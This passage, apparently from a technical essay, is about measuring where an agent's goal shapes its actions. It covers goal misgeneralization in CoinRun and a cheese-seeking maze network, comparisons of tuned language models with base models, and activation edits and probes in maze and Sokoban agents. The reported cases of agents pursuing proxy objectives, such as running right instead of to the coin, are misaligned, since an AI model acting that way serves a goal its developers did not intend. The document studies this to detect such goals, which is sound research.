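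Measuring goal information requires comparing an agent's actions under different goals. When the goal is not an input, an experimenter cannot set it directly and needs another comparison. One can move the object that earns the reward, train several agents on different rewards, compare the agent with a policy from before its reward training, or edit the network's internal representation of the goal. Each method depends on an assumption about what the agent pursues, and that assumption can be wrong.

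### Agents that pursue something other than their reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that stays competent in an unfamiliar environment but appears to pursue a different objective, and so earns little reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

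Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward to prefer the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere.

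In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The reward function is therefore an unreliable guide to what an agent pursues. An agent that is given a goal may also pursue something else, like the robots that linked an instruction to a particular movement.

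Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the CoinRun network had learned different proxies for the coin. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a location. A map of value gaps could therefore reflect a different objective from the one that determines the agent's actions.

### Moving the rewarded object

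When an agent is rewarded for reaching an object, the object's position can serve as the goal variable, provided the agent is actually pursuing that object. The best-studied case is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

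The network has no memory and sees an image of the whole maze at every step. The image shows where the cheese is, so conditioning on the full image would again make the goal information zero. An experimenter therefore has to separate the cheese's position, C, from everything else in the image, X, and use I(A;C|X), where A is the network's move. To measure this, they would keep the walls and the mouse fixed, draw the cheese in each free square in turn, and compare the network's move probabilities with their average.

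*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the square where one would expect this profile to peak, though it does not calculate the profile. At this "decision square", the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each.

The decision square depends only on the maze and the cheese, so it isn't necessarily a decision state. Suppose one branch of a fork leads to the corner, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either branch. An agent that always follows the cheese has 1 bit of cheese information at the fork, while an agent that always heads for the corner has none. An agent that always takes the corner branch when the cheese is there, but takes the other branch only 70% of the time when the cheese is there, has 0.49 bits.

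In 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the top-right corner. It was also more likely to reach cheese that was close to the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line.

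The effect of straight-line distance would be surprising in an agent that collected its reward as fast as possible, since only the number of steps affects the time. But this effect is the least certain of the three. The two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.89), and leaving out straight-line distance lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In a second batch of mazes, leaving it out made no difference.

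Mini and colleagues show statistically that the layout affects the network's choice between the two places. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, but a single preference that weighs both places by distance could produce the same pattern.

Moving the cheese can't show where the corner's location affects the mouse's moves. If the mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, its moves carry no information about the cheese's position anywhere along the route. Moving the corner requires changing the walls, which can change the mouse's next move simply because the route is different. An agent that always fled from the cheese could also have the same information profile as one that always approached it, so the experimenter has to check where the agent ends up.

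*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a rebuilt version of the cheese maze that would suit such tests. Some of its automatic edits move the cheese, and others change the maze but leave the cheese in place.

### Training a family of agents

A researcher could also train several agents on different rewards and treat the reward as the goal variable. The default policy at each state is then the average of the agents' policies, much like the distilled policy that Distral learns during training. This approach assumes that differences in the agents' behavior come from their rewards.

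Two networks with the same reward can also differ by chance. In Strouse and colleagues' open grid, agents without an information penalty learned different mixtures of early and late turns, depending on their initialization. Researchers can separate this variation from the effect of the reward by training several networks for each reward, just as they can separate the effect of a goal's wording from the effect of the goal itself by using several paraphrases.

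The maze experiments include something close to such a family. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, placing the cheese within the top-right 1×1 region for the first, 2×2 for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues found that the networks with the two smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The other 13 did so at least sometimes, and all 13 were more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner or few steps from the decision square. A shorter straight-line distance from the decision square made reaching the cheese more likely in nine of these networks, had no effect in three, and made it less likely in one.

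All 15 networks earned the same reward for reaching the cheese. If G is the reward function, its entropy is zero for this family too, even though the networks learned to pursue different things. A useful family would need to vary the reward while keeping the training mazes the same. Even then, the profile would describe the effect of reward across the family, and the agent being studied might have turned out differently. Training a family also takes a lot of compute, especially for large language models.

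### Comparing the agent with an earlier policy

One could instead compare the agent's policy with a single reference policy, π_ref, from before reward training. The profile is then KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)) at each state. This assumes that π_ref behaves as the agent would without its objective.

For an agent trained from scratch, that comparison is not very useful. An untrained network moves roughly at random, and choosing one move with certainty is 2 bits from a random choice among four. In the T-maze with its goal always on the left, the trained agent is therefore 2 bits from the reference at the junction and in every cell of the stem. The profile is flat because the agent had to learn to climb the stem as well as to turn.

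Language models are better suited to this comparison because a base model, which has only learned to predict text, can already write fluently. There is also a theoretical reason to use it. Some reinforcement-learning methods penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy then has the same form as under the penalty on goal information, with π_ref in place of the default policy. With β as the weight of the penalty and natural logarithms, this means that

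β · ln [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) = β · ln Σ π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β), summed over the actions a. V(s) is a kind of average value of the reference policy's options. If training reached this optimum, the change in a token's probability would show how much more that token was worth than the alternatives. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, some methods leave out the penalty, and a habit learned in one context can spread to contexts where it earns nothing.

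### Which tokens change after tuning

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with versions tuned on example answers and human feedback. The tuned model generates an answer, and at each position the base model ranks possible next tokens given the same preceding text. A position is "unshifted" if the tuned model's most likely token ranks first in the base model, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

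According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the base and tuned models chose nearly the same tokens at most positions, and the differences mainly involved stylistic tokens such as discourse markers. The differences also became less frequent as the answer got longer, probably because the tuned model's earlier words made the base model more likely to continue the same way.

*Nudging* (2024) reports that base and tuned models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. The base model's first choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning mattered. The method inserts the tuned model's tokens where the base model is uncertain, to make it behave more like a tuned model.

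Part of this pattern comes from measuring ranks. If the base model's top two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, training has to change the logarithm of their ratio by only 0.13 to reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005, the required change is 5.3. The same training pressure will therefore change the ranking much more often at uncertain positions. The KL divergence at each position would be a better measure because it also reflects probability changes that don't affect the ranking.

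Later studies found changes in content as well as style. *ADEPT* (2025) describes a model trained further on medical text, whose shifted tokens were mostly medical terms. That training used no reward, so a shifted token can reflect new knowledge rather than an objective.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) covers imitation of worked examples and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. In one comparison, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. The paper interprets the GRPO results as a selective correction of the parts most relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning. But its evidence on which tokens changed consists of word clouds, and a word such as "therefore" could begin a useful step or just make the answer sound more careful.

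The line between objective and style isn't always clear. If human raters prefer a friendly opening, training rewards friendliness, and a shifted token in the first sentence reflects part of what the model learned to do. To test whether a shifted token helps the model answer correctly, one could replace it with the base model's choice, let the tuned model finish the answer, and measure how often the result is still correct. Doing this at each position would give a measure like L(s), the reward an agent loses by following its default for one step, with the base model as the default.

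### Editing the goal inside the network

Some networks contain an internal signal for the goal that researchers can change directly. Researchers who do this assume that they have found the right signal and that the network responds to edited values as it would to natural ones.

Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the maze network follows the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze image. To test these channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

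Across all free squares in 30 mazes, a similar replacement changed the move probabilities by an average of only 1.26% with randomly placed cheese and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. These figures are average changes in probability, so they aren't directly comparable with the 40% and 11%. But the contrast would be expected if the cheese's position mattered mainly at a few squares. Confirming this would require applying the same measure at decision squares and at other squares.

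Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse. When they set a single value in one channel to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even though the network has 32,768 values at that point. This control was limited, and it was weaker for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In 13×13 mazes, the average probability per step of following the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time.

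Moving the cheese in the image worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Editing these channels therefore has no advantage over moving the cheese for finding decision states. Editing channels would be more useful for an objective that has no visible object to move.

They also tried to change how strongly the mouse was drawn to the top-right corner. They took a maze, opened a path to a higher point at the top right, and recorded how the network's activity changed. Adding this difference vector to the network's activity in ordinary runs made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision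 square from 0.81 to 0.03, while adding it had almost no effect. Turner, who supervised the project, reports that the two vectors can be combined.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detected rather than how strongly cheese attracted it. The vector also worked only when subtracted. This makes it a poor basis for a goal variable, which needs at least two settings that are real alternatives for the network.

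The online post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network closer to its output. High activity in channel 121 made the mouse go up. Going up nearly always led towards the cheese when the cheese was in its training region, but often led towards the corner instead when the cheese was elsewhere. Setting the channel to zero raised the success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner.

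This doesn't show that the edit made the mouse value cheese more. The mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner, so any edit that discouraged upward moves could have helped. The closer an edited signal is to the output, the more it resembles an instruction to make a particular move.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with memory that had learned the game on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square.

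The probes predicted these moves much better than similar classifiers that received only the board. Together, the probes' predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows average success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

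| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer path | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the longer way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were equally strong but used values from untrained probes. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points in the path test, so the lead over them is clearest for box pushes in the third layer.

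These edits changed the agent's route but not its objective, since the agent still put every box on a target. They don't show where the objective influences the agent, but they complicate the idea that this happens at a fork. The Sokoban agent may settle on a route several steps before the two routes separate. A profile of its moves would peak at the fork, but an edit made to its plan much earlier could still change the route. Finding decision states in such an agent therefore involves measuring both where its moves would differ and when a change to its plan can still make them differ.

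### A single score for the whole policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the zero-entropy problem with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which needs only one objective. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG = max E[Σ (log π_U(a|s) − log 1/|A|)], summed over the agent's decisions.

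Here |A| is the number of possible actions, and π_U is a model of an agent that achieves some level of utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over all such levels, so even a clumsy agent can have a positive score.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse's moves also gives an 80% probability to moving towards the cheese. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats.

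Treating the cheese's position as the goal variable gives the same numbers, because the mouse's default policy goes left half the time and right half the time, which matches the random guess. The measures differ when an agent has to make moves that don't depend on its goal. In the T-maze with its goal always on the left, each of the four moves contributes 2 bits to MEG, for a total of 8 bits. Splitting the total by state would give the junction no higher a score than a cell in the stem.

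MEG can still help to identify which objective an agent pursues. In CoinRun, one could compare the score for "reach the coin" with the score for "reach the right-hand end" on levels where the coin is in the middle. The same comparison at each step would also give a location. If π₁ and π₂ are the models for two candidate objectives, then

log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s)

is close to zero wherever both predict the same move, and large where the agent's move fits one much better than the other. In the cheese maze, the difference would be small on the shared route and large at the decision square. This is a proposal, and it only works if the researcher has thought of the right two objectives.

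*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, that MEG's definition has conceptual and technical problems, and that researchers who look for goals inside a network have trouble saying which internal states count as goals. The objection is strongest against a single score for how goal-directed a system is. An experiment can still determine whether moving the cheese changes the mouse's next move, although the researcher has to decide what to move.

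### Choosing a substitute

For an agent in a world of visible objects, moving the rewarded object is the best way to locate the objective's influence. This method works on the actual agent without retraining, gives a value for every state, and usually stays closer to the network's normal inputs than an internal edit. It can also show that the experimenter has assumed the wrong objective. If an agent like the one in CoinRun runs purposefully to the end of the level but has almost no coin information in any state, it isn't pursuing the coin, and the experimenter can try moving something else.

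Editing an agent's internals is most useful for checking that result, or when the suspected objective doesn't involve an object that can be moved. Studying a family of agents can show what difference a reward makes in general, but it takes a lot of resources and gives less certainty about any one agent.

Many objectives of a language model, such as giving answers that raters like, do not correspond to a location in a scene. For these objectives, the base model is the most practical comparison. The positions in the text where the tuned model departs from the base model show where training changed its choice of words, but they are only candidate decision states. A replacement test is needed at each position to determine whether the change affects the model's success at what it was rewarded for.
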